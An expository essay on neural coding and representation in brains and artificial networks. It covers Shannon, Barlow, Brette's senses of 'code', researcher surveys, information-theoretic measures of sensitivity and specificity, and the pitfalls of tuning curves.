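# When Neural Activity Counts as a Code: Correspondence, Representation and the Reading of Network Activations

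## What it means to say that neural activity encodes something

Neural coding is the study of how the electrical activity of nerve cells relates to what an animal senses, remembers and does. Researchers who work on artificial neural networks, such as language models and image classifiers, study a similar relation between the numbers inside a network and the inputs that produce them, and they usually call it representation. Both fields make claims of the same form. A neuroscientist writes "this neuron encodes orientation", where orientation is the tilt of a bar or edge in front of the animal's eye. An interpretability researcher, who studies how a trained network arrives at its outputs, writes "this layer represents truth", where truth is a property of the statements given to a language model.

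Each sentence has a modest reading and a strong one. On the modest reading, someone who sees only the neuron's activity can infer the tilt of the bar, and someone who sees only the numbers in the layer can infer whether the statement was true. On the strong reading, the activity stands for the tilt to the animal, and the numbers stand for truth to the network. Recordings alone can establish the modest reading, but researchers disagree about what else is needed to establish the strong one.

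### Spikes, activations and the tools for reading them

Neurons communicate mainly by spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a nerve fibre. The spikes on one fibre have nearly the same size and duration. *Neural Coding* (Perkel and Bullock, 1968), a Neurosciences Research Program workshop report, therefore treats spikes as points in time, so that only their timing can carry information. A standard summary of that timing is the firing rate, the number of spikes per second. The encyclopedia article *Neural coding* traces the experimental basis for this measure to 1926, when Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman hung weights from a muscle and found that heavier weights produced more spikes in the muscle's sensory nerves.

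To find out what a neuron responds to, an experimenter varies one property of the stimulus, holds the rest fixed and plots the neuron's average response against that property. This plot is called a tuning curve. If the neuron has a preferred orientation, the curve peaks there. For example, the neuron might fire 40 times a second for a vertical bar, 20 times for a slanted one and hardly at all for a horizontal one.

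An artificial network consists of simple computing units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights learned in training, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the unit's activation. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per unit.

A tuning curve describes how activity depends on the stimulus, while a decoder is a procedure, built by the researcher, that estimates a property of the stimulus from recorded activity. Interpretability researchers call a decoder for an artificial network a probe. It is usually a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. To probe for truth, a researcher runs many true and false statements through a language model, records the activation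 vectors at one layer, fits the weights on some of the statements and tests them on the others. Decoders and probes do not alter the system. In activation patching, the researcher intervenes by copying activations from a run on one input into a run on another, then measures how the output changes.

### From the telegraph to the nerve

The word "code" came to neuroscience from communication engineering. Morse code pairs each letter of the alphabet with a sequence of short and long pulses. One operator uses a table of these pairs to turn letters into pulses and sends them down a wire, and a second operator uses the same table to turn them back into letters.

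Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) puts this kind of arrangement into general form. It defines the fundamental problem of communication as "reproducing at one point either exactly or approximately a message selected at another point". In Shannon's system, a source produces a message, a transmitter turns it into a signal, and a channel carries the signal, which noise can corrupt along the way. A receiver then rebuilds the message for the destination, the person or thing it is meant for.

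Shannon acknowledged that messages often have meaning but treated it as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The system has to work for any message in a set of possible messages, so the natural measure of information is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A teletype with 32 equally likely symbols conveys five bits per symbol, whether or not the symbols spell anything meaningful. The frequency of symbols also matters. Telegraphers save time because E, the most common English letter, has the shortest symbol, a single dot, while rare letters such as Q have long ones. In *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon and Weaver (1949) called the accurate transmission of symbols the technical problem and placed it at the first of three levels, below the questions of meaning and of effect on the recipient. Leaving out meaning does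 no harm in a telegraph system, because the people at both ends supply it.

Horace Barlow, a physiologist at Cambridge, applied this vocabulary to the senses. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages* (Barlow, 1961), he asked what purpose is served by sensory relays, the stations where incoming fibres pass their signals on to further neurons. He treated nerve pathways as noiseless and divided time into short intervals, in each of which a fibre either has an impulse or has none. A message was then a pattern of impulses, for instance across ten fibres during a tenth of a second. He defined a relay's code as the full list of input messages, each with the output message that results from it, so the definition requires only a correspondence between the two.

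Barlow's main hypothesis was that relays recode messages to use few impulses for common inputs and many only for rare ones, much as Morse code uses a single dot for E. In his smallest example, two fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two others, X and Y, leave it. The four possible inputs can be paired with the four possible outputs in 24 ways without losing information. The pairing that uses the fewest impulses on average assigns the most common input to silence in both X and Y, and the rarest to impulses in both. If A and B are usually silent and B almost never fires without A, one of the output fibres will fire exactly when A and B differ. A physiologist recording from that fibre could not describe it adequately by its response to A or to B alone.

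Barlow called his assumptions oversimple and unproved, and wrote that he did not mean to force the experimental facts to fit his ideas. He also wanted physiologists to look at how animals use their senses, so use was the point of his inquiry even though his definition of a code does not mention it.

Perkel and Bullock were more wary of the word "code", which they regarded as a borrowed metaphor. They called the nervous system "a communication machine", but said they meant "information" in its everyday sense, which cannot necessarily be measured in bits. They noted that the genetic code closely resembles a cryptographer's code because fixed rules match the 64 possible nucleotide triplets to 20 amino acids. In the nervous system, by contrast, timing matters, noise is nearly everywhere, and there is rarely a small fixed set of symbols to translate.

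They still kept the term and gave it a broad working definition, "the representation and transformation of information in the nervous system". In their scheme, a full description of a neural code names the thing represented, the process that turns it into a signal, the transmission of the signal, and its interpretation by the neurons that receive it. They avoided calling the last step "decoding" because the receiving neurons almost never restore a copy of the original message and instead change their own activity in response.

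This scheme sets a higher standard than Barlow's list of inputs and outputs. Perkel and Bullock used the term "candidate code" for activity that varies systematically with some property. It becomes an established code only when someone shows that the animal uses it. As a caution, they cited Donald Wilson's report at the workshop that nerve signals in the locust accurately track wing position, but that the insect apparently makes no use of them. By their count, most of the workshop's examples remained candidates.

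### Three senses of a code

Half a century later, the theoretical neuroscientist Romain Brette distinguished technical, representational and causal senses of "code" in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2018). The retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that turns light into spikes, illustrates all three.

In the technical sense, the retina encodes an image because the spikes correspond to the image, so an observer with enough recordings can estimate one from the other. In the representational sense, the spikes stand for the image to the brain that receives them. In the causal sense, light causes the spikes, and the spikes affect a reader, the later neurons to which the optic nerve leads. Without the causal sense, a code would have no direction. Nobody says that the image encodes the spikes, even though an observer could also predict the spikes from the image.

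Brette claims that neural activity can be a code in the technical sense without being one in the representational or causal sense. This is easy to overlook in the retina, where light clearly drives the spikes and the brain clearly depends on them for sight. But a scientist may know that the firing rate of a neuron deep in the cortex varies with orientation and still know very little about what that firing does.

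Correspondence alone is not enough to make something a code in the ordinary sense. Rain is more common when air pressure is low, so someone who sees rain through a window can infer that the pressure has probably fallen. Low pressure even helps to cause rain, and rain has effects of its own. Still, nobody says that rain encodes air pressure, because no system uses the rain as a stand-in for the pressure. The person's inference doesn't make the rain a code. A neuroscientist recording spikes with an electrode is in a similar position until there is evidence about what the rest of the brain does with them.

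Brette concluded that the coding metaphor cannot be a valid basis for theories of brain function. One can accept the distinction between the senses without accepting this conclusion, which goes well beyond it. The journal lists 27 commentaries on the article, including one by David Barack and Andrew Jaegle that critiques his conceptual analysis.

### Measuring a correspondence

An advantage of the technical sense is that it can be measured. The standard measure is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For example, if an experimenter shows a vertical bar 50 times and a horizontal bar 50 times, and records whether a neuron fires each time, the mutual information is how much knowing whether the neuron fired reduces uncertainty, on average, about which bar was shown.

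| | Spike | No spike | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Horizontal bar | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Before looking at the neuron, an observer considers the two orientations equally likely. Uncertainty is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possibilities, here 1 bit. The probability that the bar is vertical rises to 80% after a spike and falls to 20% after silence, leaving 0.72 bits of uncertainty in either case. The mutual information is the difference, about 0.28 bits per trial.

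The general definition, for a property X and an activity Y, is

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂( p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) )

where the sum runs over all the cells of the table. The fraction compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y were unrelated. Each of the two common cells contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), or 0.271, and each of the two rare cells contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or −0.132, which again makes 0.278. With 25 trials in every cell the result would be zero. With a spike for every vertical bar and none for any horizontal one, it would be a full bit.

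The formula gives the same result if X and Y are exchanged, so the bar carries exactly as much information about the spike as the spike carries about the bar. It also gives the same 0.28 bits if the two rows of the table are swapped, as they would be for a neuron that preferred horizontal bars. The table does not include what the animal did. An ideal observer, a theoretical decoder that makes the best possible use of the data, would identify the orientation correctly on 80 per cent of these trials even if the neuron's spikes had no effect on anything.

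### Information, usability and use

In *Use and usability*, philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists try to order the different things their fields mean by "representation" (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish three levels: representations as information, as usable, and as used.

At Level 1, any internal state that carries information about something represents it. Neural activity that correlates with a stimulus represents the stimulus, a hidden layer represents the network's input, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This definition suits much of machine learning, where researchers want to compare layers mathematically without first settling what a representation is. They might test, for example, whether a layer keeps everything the task requires and discards the rest. The definition also ties "representation" to something measurable. Baker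 and colleagues note that a neuroscientist who finds that neural responses correlate with a stimulus has Level 1 evidence, even though people often take "representation" to imply that later brain areas use the information.

But Level 1 does not determine exactly what a state represents. Cells in the primary visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one carry information about edges in the image, boundaries between objects and fragments of texture, and at Level 1 they represent all of these at once. Level 1 is also hard to apply to imagined things, since there is no present stimulus for the activity to correlate with. Finally, it does not allow for error. Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual system seems to misrepresent where the object is, but their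 brain states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, just as the neuron in the table gets the same score when its rows are swapped.

Level 2 adds the requirement that the information be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. The retina's output contains information about which object is in view, but only an elaborate decoder could extract it. Later in the visual pathway, in the inferotemporal cortex, a linear decoder can recover properties of objects. Researchers treat this as a sign that the information is usable, because a later neuron or layer could plausibly compute a similar weighted sum. By a theorem of information theory, processing can never add information about the input, but it can make that information easier to use. Level 2 therefore explains why a brain or network should process its input at all.

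Once we assume a task for a brain region, we can say what counts as an error. People sometimes see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose, as Baker and colleagues do, that sockets and real faces produce the same activity in the fusiform face area, a region of the visual cortex associated with faces. At Level 1, that activity correctly represents "a face or something like one". But if the region's task is to help identify other people, the response to a socket is a mistake.

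But the researcher supplies both the task and the decoder. A linear decoder may underestimate what real neurons can read out, since they can compute nonlinear functions, or overestimate it, since each neuron connects to only some of its neighbours. Two researchers who assume different tasks can reach different conclusions about what a region represents, and Level 2 offers no way to decide between them. Nor does it rule out that the state does nothing, like the locust's wing signal. A Level 2 finding therefore supports only an account of how the system could work.

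At Level 3, a state counts as a representation only if the system uses it, meaning that it affects later processing or behaviour. For motion perception, part of the evidence is that intervening on a motion-sensitive area of a monkey's cortex alters the animal's judgements of direction. For a language model, Baker and colleagues ask for a demonstration that changing the internal states changes the outputs in a predictable way. A misrepresentation at this level is a state that produces behaviour suited to circumstances that don't exist, as when a hand closes on empty air. Baker and colleagues call the prism glasses case misuse at this level, because the visual system still has good, usable information about where the object is but that information guides the arm wrongly.

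Evidence that a brain uses a pattern of activity is hard to get, because stimulation or inactivation often affects a whole region. Such evidence can also leave open what the activity represents. Physiologists have known for decades that activity in part of the frog's midbrain makes the frog snap at prey, but whether that activity represents food or just small moving objects is still debated. Level 3 also excludes states that matter only later. Someone who memorises a foreign phrase by sound, without understanding it, stores a pattern that has almost no influence on how they respond to the language. Once they learn the language, the same pattern will strongly influence their responses, and a researcher who studies learning needs a concept that covers the pattern before then.

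For these reasons, Baker and colleagues decline to rank the levels. They present them as concepts for different research aims, so a Level 3 study is not automatically better. An engineer adapting a trained network to a new task needs the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network used it. But someone explaining why the original network gave a particular answer needs to know whether it used that information. Two people who dispute whether a layer "represents truth" may therefore agree on the facts, if one is satisfied by a probe that can decode truth from the layer and the other also requires an intervention showing that the network uses it.

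Level 1 is close to Brette's technical sense, and Level 3 includes the part of his causal sense that concerns effects on a reader. No level matches his representational sense as closely. Baker and colleagues think it plausible that a system could have representations at all three levels and still lack a mind, beliefs or any real understanding of what it represents. They leave open what else those would require.

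## Evidence from surveys: what researchers mean by "representation"

Brette's criticism of the coding metaphor rests partly on the claim that his colleagues show that neural activity is a code in the technical sense, then write as if they had shown that it is a code in the representational sense. Since this claim is about how researchers use words, one way to check it is to survey them.

Vilarroya (2017), in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion*, asked researchers in two areas of neuroscience what they mean by "representation". One group studies place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The other uses multivariate pattern analysis, in which a classifier learns to tell from the pattern of activity in a brain scan what a person was looking at. Vilarroya searched for papers from 2010 to 2015 that used "represent" or related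 words, and emailed 266 of their authors. He asked for their intuitive definition of representation, whether and how one could measure it, and whether the unit of analysis should be the cell, the local population or the network. He received 102 answers.

All but one of the respondents described representation as a relation between neural activity and something else, usually in the environment, but they characterized the relation differently. Some said the activity points to the feature or carries information about it, and others said it encodes, maps or mirrors it. Vilarroya thought most of them could accept a minimal definition of neural representation as activity that "stands for" some environmental feature in the workings of the brain. This definition uses the representational sense, but the respondents accepted almost any statistic that detects a reliable correlation, including mutual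 information, as a measure of representation. Such statistics measure it in the other sense, and this mismatch is close to what Brette complains of.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Vilarroya kept only papers that used "represent" to mean standing for something, to exclude sentences like "Figure 1 represents the position of the cell", so he partly selected for the definition he found. His email also gave mutual information and reliable correlations as examples of possible measures. And at least one respondent acknowledged that some so-called representations will be "merely epiphenomenal", useful to the experimenter but with no direct bearing on how the brain works.

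Vilarroya himself required more than correlation. The represented feature had to matter to the organism. Otherwise, activity that occurred reliably and only in response to things lighter than 125 grams could count as representing that category, even if the category meant nothing to the animal. The activity also had to be able to perform its function when the feature was absent, as in memory or planning, though he admitted that current methods might not be able to test this directly.

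### Asking researchers to apply the word

In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) described experiments to researchers and asked whether the word "represents" applied, rather than asking for a definition. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised the survey online. Of the 736 people who completed it, they analysed the answers of 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers, most of them in the United States.

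Each participant read four short accounts of research on how the brain responds to pictures of things such as faces and houses. The accounts drew on work on the fusiform face area. Participants then rated six descriptions of the brain's response on a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). Three were intentional ("represents", "is about" and "identifies" the stimulus), meaning that they treat the activity as standing for something, as a sign does. Two were causal ("responds to" and "processes" the stimulus). The last, "carries information", is the closest to the technical sense. Three of the accounts came in two versions, which Favela and Machery assigned at random.

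| Account | Versions | Willingness to say "represents" |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A single neuron, or a whole brain area | No difference found |
| Specificity | Responds only to faces, or to houses as well | Higher for faces only among psychologists; no significant difference among neuroscientists |
| Function | Correlation only, or correlation plus a role in a wider network | No difference found |
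| Error | A face area responds once to a house (one version) | Neuroscientists and psychologists would not say that it misrepresented the house |

Neuroscientists and psychologists accepted the causal descriptions and "carries information". For "represents" and the other two intentional terms, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree", and the answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. Yet a large majority in all three disciplines said that cognition involves representations, so the neuroscientists and psychologists seem to have been unsure only about whether a particular case counted as one.

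The disciplines differed little. The clearest difference was that philosophers were less reluctant to call the brain's response a mistake. Favela and Machery had predicted this, because most philosophers who work on representation think that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent. They argued that if scientists never accept that a brain area has got something wrong, the scientists' concept may not separate representations from natural signs like smoke, which carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it. They concluded in the paper that the concept seems imprecise. Their later summary for a philosophy blog, *Precis of "Investigating the Concept of Representation"*, more bluntly calls it "unclear" and "confused".

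A reader of the blog suggested a simpler explanation for the answers about error. Scientists may want to know much more about what a brain area does before they call its response an error. Favela and Machery conceded that they could not rule this out with their data, but pointed out that the fusiform face area is well known for its role in processing faces.

### What the answers say about Brette's claim

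Neuroscientists agreed less readily that the activity represents faces than that it carries information about them, so they were not simply confusing the two senses. This surprised Favela and Machery, who had predicted that scientists would treat all six descriptions alike.

But the distinction neuroscientists drew may not be the one Brette wants. They were no more willing to say "represents" when given evidence that a wider network uses the response, so a lack of such evidence does not seem to explain their reluctance. This null result deserves some caution because, as the philosopher Ben Baker notes in his *Commentary on Favela and Machery*, a short scenario can blur two ideas of function: the causal part that something plays in a larger system and the purpose for which it evolved. He suggests separate scenarios for a small process found in one species and for a large, evolutionarily old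 one.

Researchers may also write papers less carefully than they answer questionnaires. Someone who sees "carries information" and "represents" side by side on a screen is reminded that the two differ. Papers on the fusiform face area freely attribute face representations to it, and Favela and Machery wondered why their participants were so reluctant to do the same. A paper could slide, in the way Brette describes, from results that report a correlation to a title that claims a representation. Detecting this would require comparing what papers measure with what they conclude, which neither survey did.

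A survey also cannot show whether a usage is right. If every neuroscientist agreed that the fusiform face area represents faces, we would learn what they mean by the word, but we would still have to study the brain to find out whether the activity stands for faces to the brain. Uncertainty about the word does not show that it is useless. Richmond (2023), in a commentary also titled *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, objects that Favela and Machery only tested whether scientists can sort brain activity into representations and non-representations. Engineers who model traffic with fluid mechanics presumably would not agree that traffic is a fluid, but they still find the concept useful. Richmond would rather ask what researchers can predict or generalise by describing activity as a representation.

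We can also learn little about interpretability research from these results. Favela and Machery first planned to recruit computer scientists but left them out. When Inman Harvey, who has long worked on representation in AI, raised the absence of AI researchers, Machery agreed that the narrow sample was a limitation. Both men had the impression that people who work on artificial neural networks talk about representations constantly. In *Intro to the Symposium*, which introduces a collection of papers on representation in brains and AI, Sprevak and Fallon report that the philosophers Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the AI concept is a different one. It differs in what gives a representation its content, whether it can misrepresent, and how the system uses it. If Poth and Schuster are right, a neuroscientist's answers are a poor guide to what an interpretability researcher means by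 "representation".

### Drop the word or live with it

Favela and Machery think that imprecision can do damage, and they give the example of a dispute about concepts. Brain scans show that areas involved in movement and perception sometimes become active when people think with a concept. Some researchers take this activity to be part of the concept, and others consider it incidental. More scans are unlikely to settle the matter without agreement on what makes activity a representation.

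One remedy is to drop the word "representation", as chemists dropped "phlogiston". The neuroscientists in the survey were already comfortable with "responds", "processes" and "carries information", so this is less drastic than it sounds. Some researchers have wanted to do this for decades. The essay *What are we talking about?* cites a 1990 paper by Walter Freeman and Christine Skarda as an unambiguous example, and includes Brette in the same group. The other remedy is to reform the concept by specifying what a representation must do and how it must depend on what it represents.

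Favela and Machery's paper doesn't favor either of the two. In the summary, they doubt that either will work, since scientists take little notice of philosophers' definitions and the word is already widely used. They also mention the option of accepting an imprecise concept, as biologists do with "gene". Several disciplines can share a word more easily if its meaning is loose.

Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, defend this option on different grounds. They think the ambiguity may well have benefits, but they mainly argue that nobody can yet remove it. In their view, neuroscientists use "representation" to explain how nervous systems produce perception, memory and decisions. Nobody yet knows whether the explanations will involve single neurons, whole networks or changes over time, or which features of the environment will matter. Even the things to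 be explained, such as working memory, lack sharp definitions. Defining "representation" precisely now would rule out some of these possibilities without evidence.

The retina illustrates the role of explanation in deciding what neurons represent. If you press on your closed eye, you may see spots of light, because retinal neurons respond to pressure as well as to light. Scientists say that these neurons represent light and not pressure, because only the response to light helps to explain vision.

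A commenter on Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's post asks how researchers will recognise a successful explanation if they can't yet specify what one looks like. The commenter adds that correlations with firing rates, however many, won't settle what the activity is about. The retina example raises a similar worry. We can dismiss pressure as what the retina represents because we already know what eyes are for, but we often lack that knowledge about other neurons. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa give a good reason not to define "representation" too early, but they don't give a reason to treat a correlation as more than a correlation in the meantime. Researchers can report exactly which relation they have found even if the word has no precise definition.

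### Four dimensions of representation

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) sorts the findings that neuroscientists cite as evidence for representation into four kinds: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. In its running example, a person looks at apples and decides whether to eat them while researchers record the person's brain activity. The property of interest, *s*, is ripeness, *r* is the recorded activity, and *n* stands for other features, such as colour.

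They define three of the dimensions with mutual information, I, and entropy, H, which is the measure of uncertainty used in the earlier example with the vertical and horizontal bars:

Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

The vertical bar means "given", so H(r|s) is the variation left in the activity once we know how ripe the apple is. All three measures range from 0 to 1.

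Sensitivity is the share of our uncertainty about ripeness that the activity removes, and specificity is the share of the variation in the activity that ripeness accounts for. Suppose half the apples are ripe and some neurons have four equally common levels of response, two that occur only for ripe apples and two only for unripe ones. We can always tell from the response whether the apple is ripe, so the mutual information is 1 bit. H(s) is also 1 bit, so the sensitivity is 1. But H(r) is 2 bits, because there are four equally likely responses, so the specificity is only 0.5. Something besides ripeness, perhaps noise or the person's alertness, determines which of the two possible levels occurs for a given apple.

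High scores on both can still mislead. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one is green, neurons that fire only for red will have perfect sensitivity to ripeness. Pohl and colleagues recommend using a variety of apple that can be green even when ripe. If ripe red, ripe green, unripe red and unripe green apples are equally common, the same neurons carry no information about ripeness, and their sensitivity falls to 0. Their invariance to colour is also 0, because colour explains all the variation in the neurons' activity among apples of the same ripeness. Neurons that followed ripeness would respond alike to ripe red and ripe green apples, apart from random noise, and would score 1 for invariance.

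Studies of numerosity, the number of items in view, face the same problem, since a cloud with more dots may also be denser or cover a larger area. Here researchers can use conditional sensitivity:

Conditional sensitivity = I(s;r|n) / H(s|n)

Here *s* is the number of dots, and *n* covers density, shape and surface area. The formula gives the share of the remaining uncertainty about number that the activity removes when those features are fixed. Neurons that respond only to surface area score 0. If number and area always rise together in the experiment, fixing the area also fixes the number, so H(s|n) is 0 and the share is undefined. The formula also can't correct for features left out of *n*.

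Functionality, like Baker and colleagues' Level 3, requires that the brain use the information. Recordings can only suggest that it does. Activity might spread from the neurons that guide the decision to neighbouring tissue that plays no part in it, and recordings from that tissue would still correlate with both the apple's ripeness and the person's choice. Pohl and colleagues therefore especially value experiments that change the activity directly while leaving the stimulus and the task alone.

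With these terms, a researcher could report that a brain area is sensitive to faces and invariant to lighting, but that nobody has tested its functionality. Favela and Machery's participants could not give such an answer. Sensitivity, specificity and invariance describe correspondence, so they belong to the technical sense. Only functionality goes beyond correspondence, because it concerns effects on later processing.

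The neuroscientist John Krakauer and the philosopher William Ramsey think this still isn't enough. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise it, their response to a 2024 version of the framework is that such approaches overstate what we gain by positing representations, because an explanation in terms of a "causal mediator" works equally well. On that account, the ripe apple causes the activity, the activity causes the person to eat, and we need not add that the activity represents ripeness. Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence based, for example, on how higher-level computations "consume" the state.

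One might worry that the four dimensions are too easy to satisfy. The float in a toilet tank would do well on all of them, because its height depends on the water level and not on the colour of the water, and lifting it by hand stops the water. But a plumber can explain the float completely without saying that it represents anything.

Pohl and colleagues ask for somewhat more than this. They expect later processes to combine the information with other information, such as the person's goals, and they say that a full understanding requires tracing it from the senses to behaviour. Activity that varies with an apple's ripeness might lead a hungry person to eat the apple, a grocer to put it on display and a cook to start a pie. If the same activity guides all three actions, it is useful to say that it represents ripeness, because that one statement covers cases that we would have to list separately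 in a purely causal account. To find this kind of flexible use, researchers would have to change the activity under several goals. An experiment in which an animal always makes the same kind of report can't reveal it.

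## Evidence from correlation: activity that varies with a property

If a neuron's response changes with the tilt of a bar by more than chance would produce, the neuron is sensitive to that tilt under the conditions of the experiment.

A tuning curve is better evidence than a correlation that someone happens to notice, because the experimenter chose the tilts. The tilt, or something that changes along with it, must therefore have caused the difference in firing. This supports half of the causal sense of a code, the claim that the property causes the activity, but it does not show how the activity affects later neurons. The curve also applies only to the conditions that the experimenter kept fixed, and averaging treats every other influence on the neuron as noise.

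A tuning curve also can't show that the experimenter plotted the right property. Cells in the heart produce spikes too, and they fire faster when a person runs faster, so a plot of their firing rate against running speed looks much like any other tuning curve. In a commentary on Brette's article, Schultz and Gava objected that this would not be a reasonable coding analysis, because it doesn't identify the appropriate variables. Brette replied, in *Neural coding: the bureaucratic model of the brain* (2019), that what makes an analysis reasonable still needs to be defined. He thought their description of neural codes as the rules by which sensory events map onto neuronal activity did not explain what is wrong with the heart example.

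### What a single cone can distinguish

Colour vision shows how much depends on the conditions that the experimenter keeps fixed. Cones, the light-sensitive cells that we use to see colour, respond more strongly to some wavelengths than to others. In a simplified model, a cone's response is

r = I × s(λ)

where I is the intensity of the light and s(λ) is the cone's sensitivity at wavelength λ. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.4 at 500 nanometres and 0.8 at 560 nanometres. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) An experimenter who keeps the intensity at 1 will measure responses of 0.4 and 0.8, and can tell from the response which of the two lights was on. But light at 500 nanometres with an intensity of 2 produces 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, which is exactly the response to the other light at an intensity of 1. Once intensity varies, as it does outside the laboratory, the response of this cone no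 longer determines the wavelength.

A second type of cone solves this problem. Call the first type A and the second type B, and let B's sensitivity be 0.6 at 500 nanometres and 0.4 at 560.

| Light | Cone A | Cone B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 nm, intensity 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 500 nm, intensity 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| 560 nm, intensity 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Both wavelengths, intensity 1 each | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

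Both responses contain the factor I, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. The ratio depends only on the two sensitivities, and it differs between the two wavelengths at any intensity.

The last row shows that even the ratio identifies a wavelength only if the light has a single wavelength. A mixture of the two lights gives a ratio of 1.2, and so would some pure light between 500 and 560 nanometres. An eye with only these two types of cone could not tell them apart. Screens use the same effect to make yellow out of red and green.

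In 1979 Francis Crick called the underlying mistake the fallacy of the overwise neuron, which means crediting a single neuron with knowledge of a property when its response also depends on other things. Cone A's response depends on the intensity of light as well as its wavelength. An experimenter who knows the intensity can measure a tuning curve for wavelength, but the curve doesn't show that the cone encodes wavelength, because the cone's response alone doesn't reveal the intensity. The same mistake is easy to make with neurons that help an animal locate sounds, because their responses depend on the kind of sound as well as its location.

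### Tuning that changes with context

Brette's original article cites evidence that the visual cortex's response to a bar also changes with the pattern surrounding the bar, the animal's task, whether the animal is moving about, and what it hears. Past stimulation also affects responses, since many sensory neurons fire less and less while a stimulus stays constant.

An influence that only scales the tuning curve is like intensity in the cone example. Suppose a mouse's neuron fires 40 times a second for a vertical bar and 20 times for a slanted one while the mouse stands still, and that running doubles both rates. A rate of 40 could then come from a vertical bar at rest or a slanted bar during a run. If running scaled a second neuron's rate by the same factor, the ratio between the two neurons' rates for a given bar would be the same whether the mouse ran or stood still.

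Division does not help if the context changes the shape of the curve or moves its peak, and sound can apparently do this. The review *Multisensory Integration* describes recordings by Chanauria and colleagues from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised cats. After 12 minutes of sound, the orientation tuning curves of neurons in both upper and lower layers had shifted significantly. *Audio-visual experience strengthens multisensory assemblies in adult mouse visual cortex* cites evidence that a sound played with a visual stimulus can sharpen orientation tuning. Depending on the sound, the visual response can become stronger or weaker.

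But we can't assume that everything that influences a neuron changes its tuning. *Seeing what you hear*, a study of how irrelevant sounds affect rats' perception of flickering patterns, concludes that sound strongly changes how much visual neurons respond but does not change their tuning for flicker rate. That conclusion comes from a model of the rats' perception, and it concerns flicker, so it doesn't contradict the recordings from cats.

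Brette concluded from such evidence that neural responses are not context-free symbols. In Morse code, a single dot means E in every context, but the same firing rate in a visual neuron can go with different tilts on different occasions.

An extreme, invented case shows how much can depend on context. Suppose vertical and horizontal bars are equally common, and a neuron in silence fires for every vertical bar and never for a horizontal one, but does the reverse when a tone sounds. An experimenter who works only in silence will measure a full bit of mutual information between the neuron's activity and the orientation. An experimenter who always plays the tone will also measure a full bit, but will draw the opposite tuning curve. If the tone instead sounds at random on half the trials of each orientation, the neuron will fire for half the vertical bars and half the horizontal ones, so an observer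 who can't hear the tone will learn nothing about orientation from its activity.

### Whether a population can supply the context

One defence is to look at more neurons. If a second neuron fires only when the tone sounds, the two together determine the bar on every trial, recovering the missing bit. The first neuron is then like the output fibre in Barlow's smallest example, whose activity can be interpreted only together with that of other fibres.

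Real neural populations can preserve information about a stimulus even when context changes the responses of individual neurons. *Estimating How Sounds Modulate Orientation Representation in the Primary Visual Cortex* reports that, in mice, pure tones improved the recorded population's representation of orientation. The tones most strongly affected neurons that responded poorly to the visual stimulus alone or were biased towards the opposite direction. A recording from only one of those neurons might show an unreliable response, even though the population distinguished orientations better with the tones than without them.

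The neuroscientists Lehky and Sereno offered a version of this defence in their commentary. As Brette summarises it, they agreed that codes defined by reference to something outside the brain, as in a tuning curve, have a conceptual problem. They proposed replacing single responses with the responses of many neurons at once, and studying how those population responses relate to each other. For instance, the activity patterns for two similar tilts might resemble each other more than those for two very different tilts. One could describe such relations without mentioning the tilts, which is why Lehky and Sereno called them "intrinsic coding".

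Brette did not think this helps, because adding more variables does not define any of them. In the tone example, nothing in the second neuron's activity specifies that it concerns a tone, or that it reverses the significance of the first neuron's activity. The experimenter knows both facts from outside. Brette also argued that it is the observer who notices the relations. Two patterns of activity can be similar without representing that they are similar.

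The defence succeeds as a claim about codes in the technical sense. If a population's activity varies with the context in the right way, an observer who knows the correspondence can recover the property even though each neuron's tuning changes. Brette's answer concerns the representational sense, and it shows that a longer list of responses is not enough for representation. It doesn't show that later neurons need a definition of each variable. A neuron excited by one type of cone and inhibited by another compares the two because of how it is connected, and it needs no separate information about wavelengths. To find out whether the brain uses a population in this way, one has to study the neurons that receive its activity, which a tuning curve does not include.

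### Naming a unit after its strongest inputs

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) write that neuroscientists have found that the activity profiles of individual neurons are often not enough to understand how a system computes. Interpretability researchers have met similar difficulties with a method that resembles a tuning experiment. They run many inputs through a network, rank them by how strongly each activates one unit, and inspect the top of the list. If the top ten images all contain dogs, they call the unit a dog detector.

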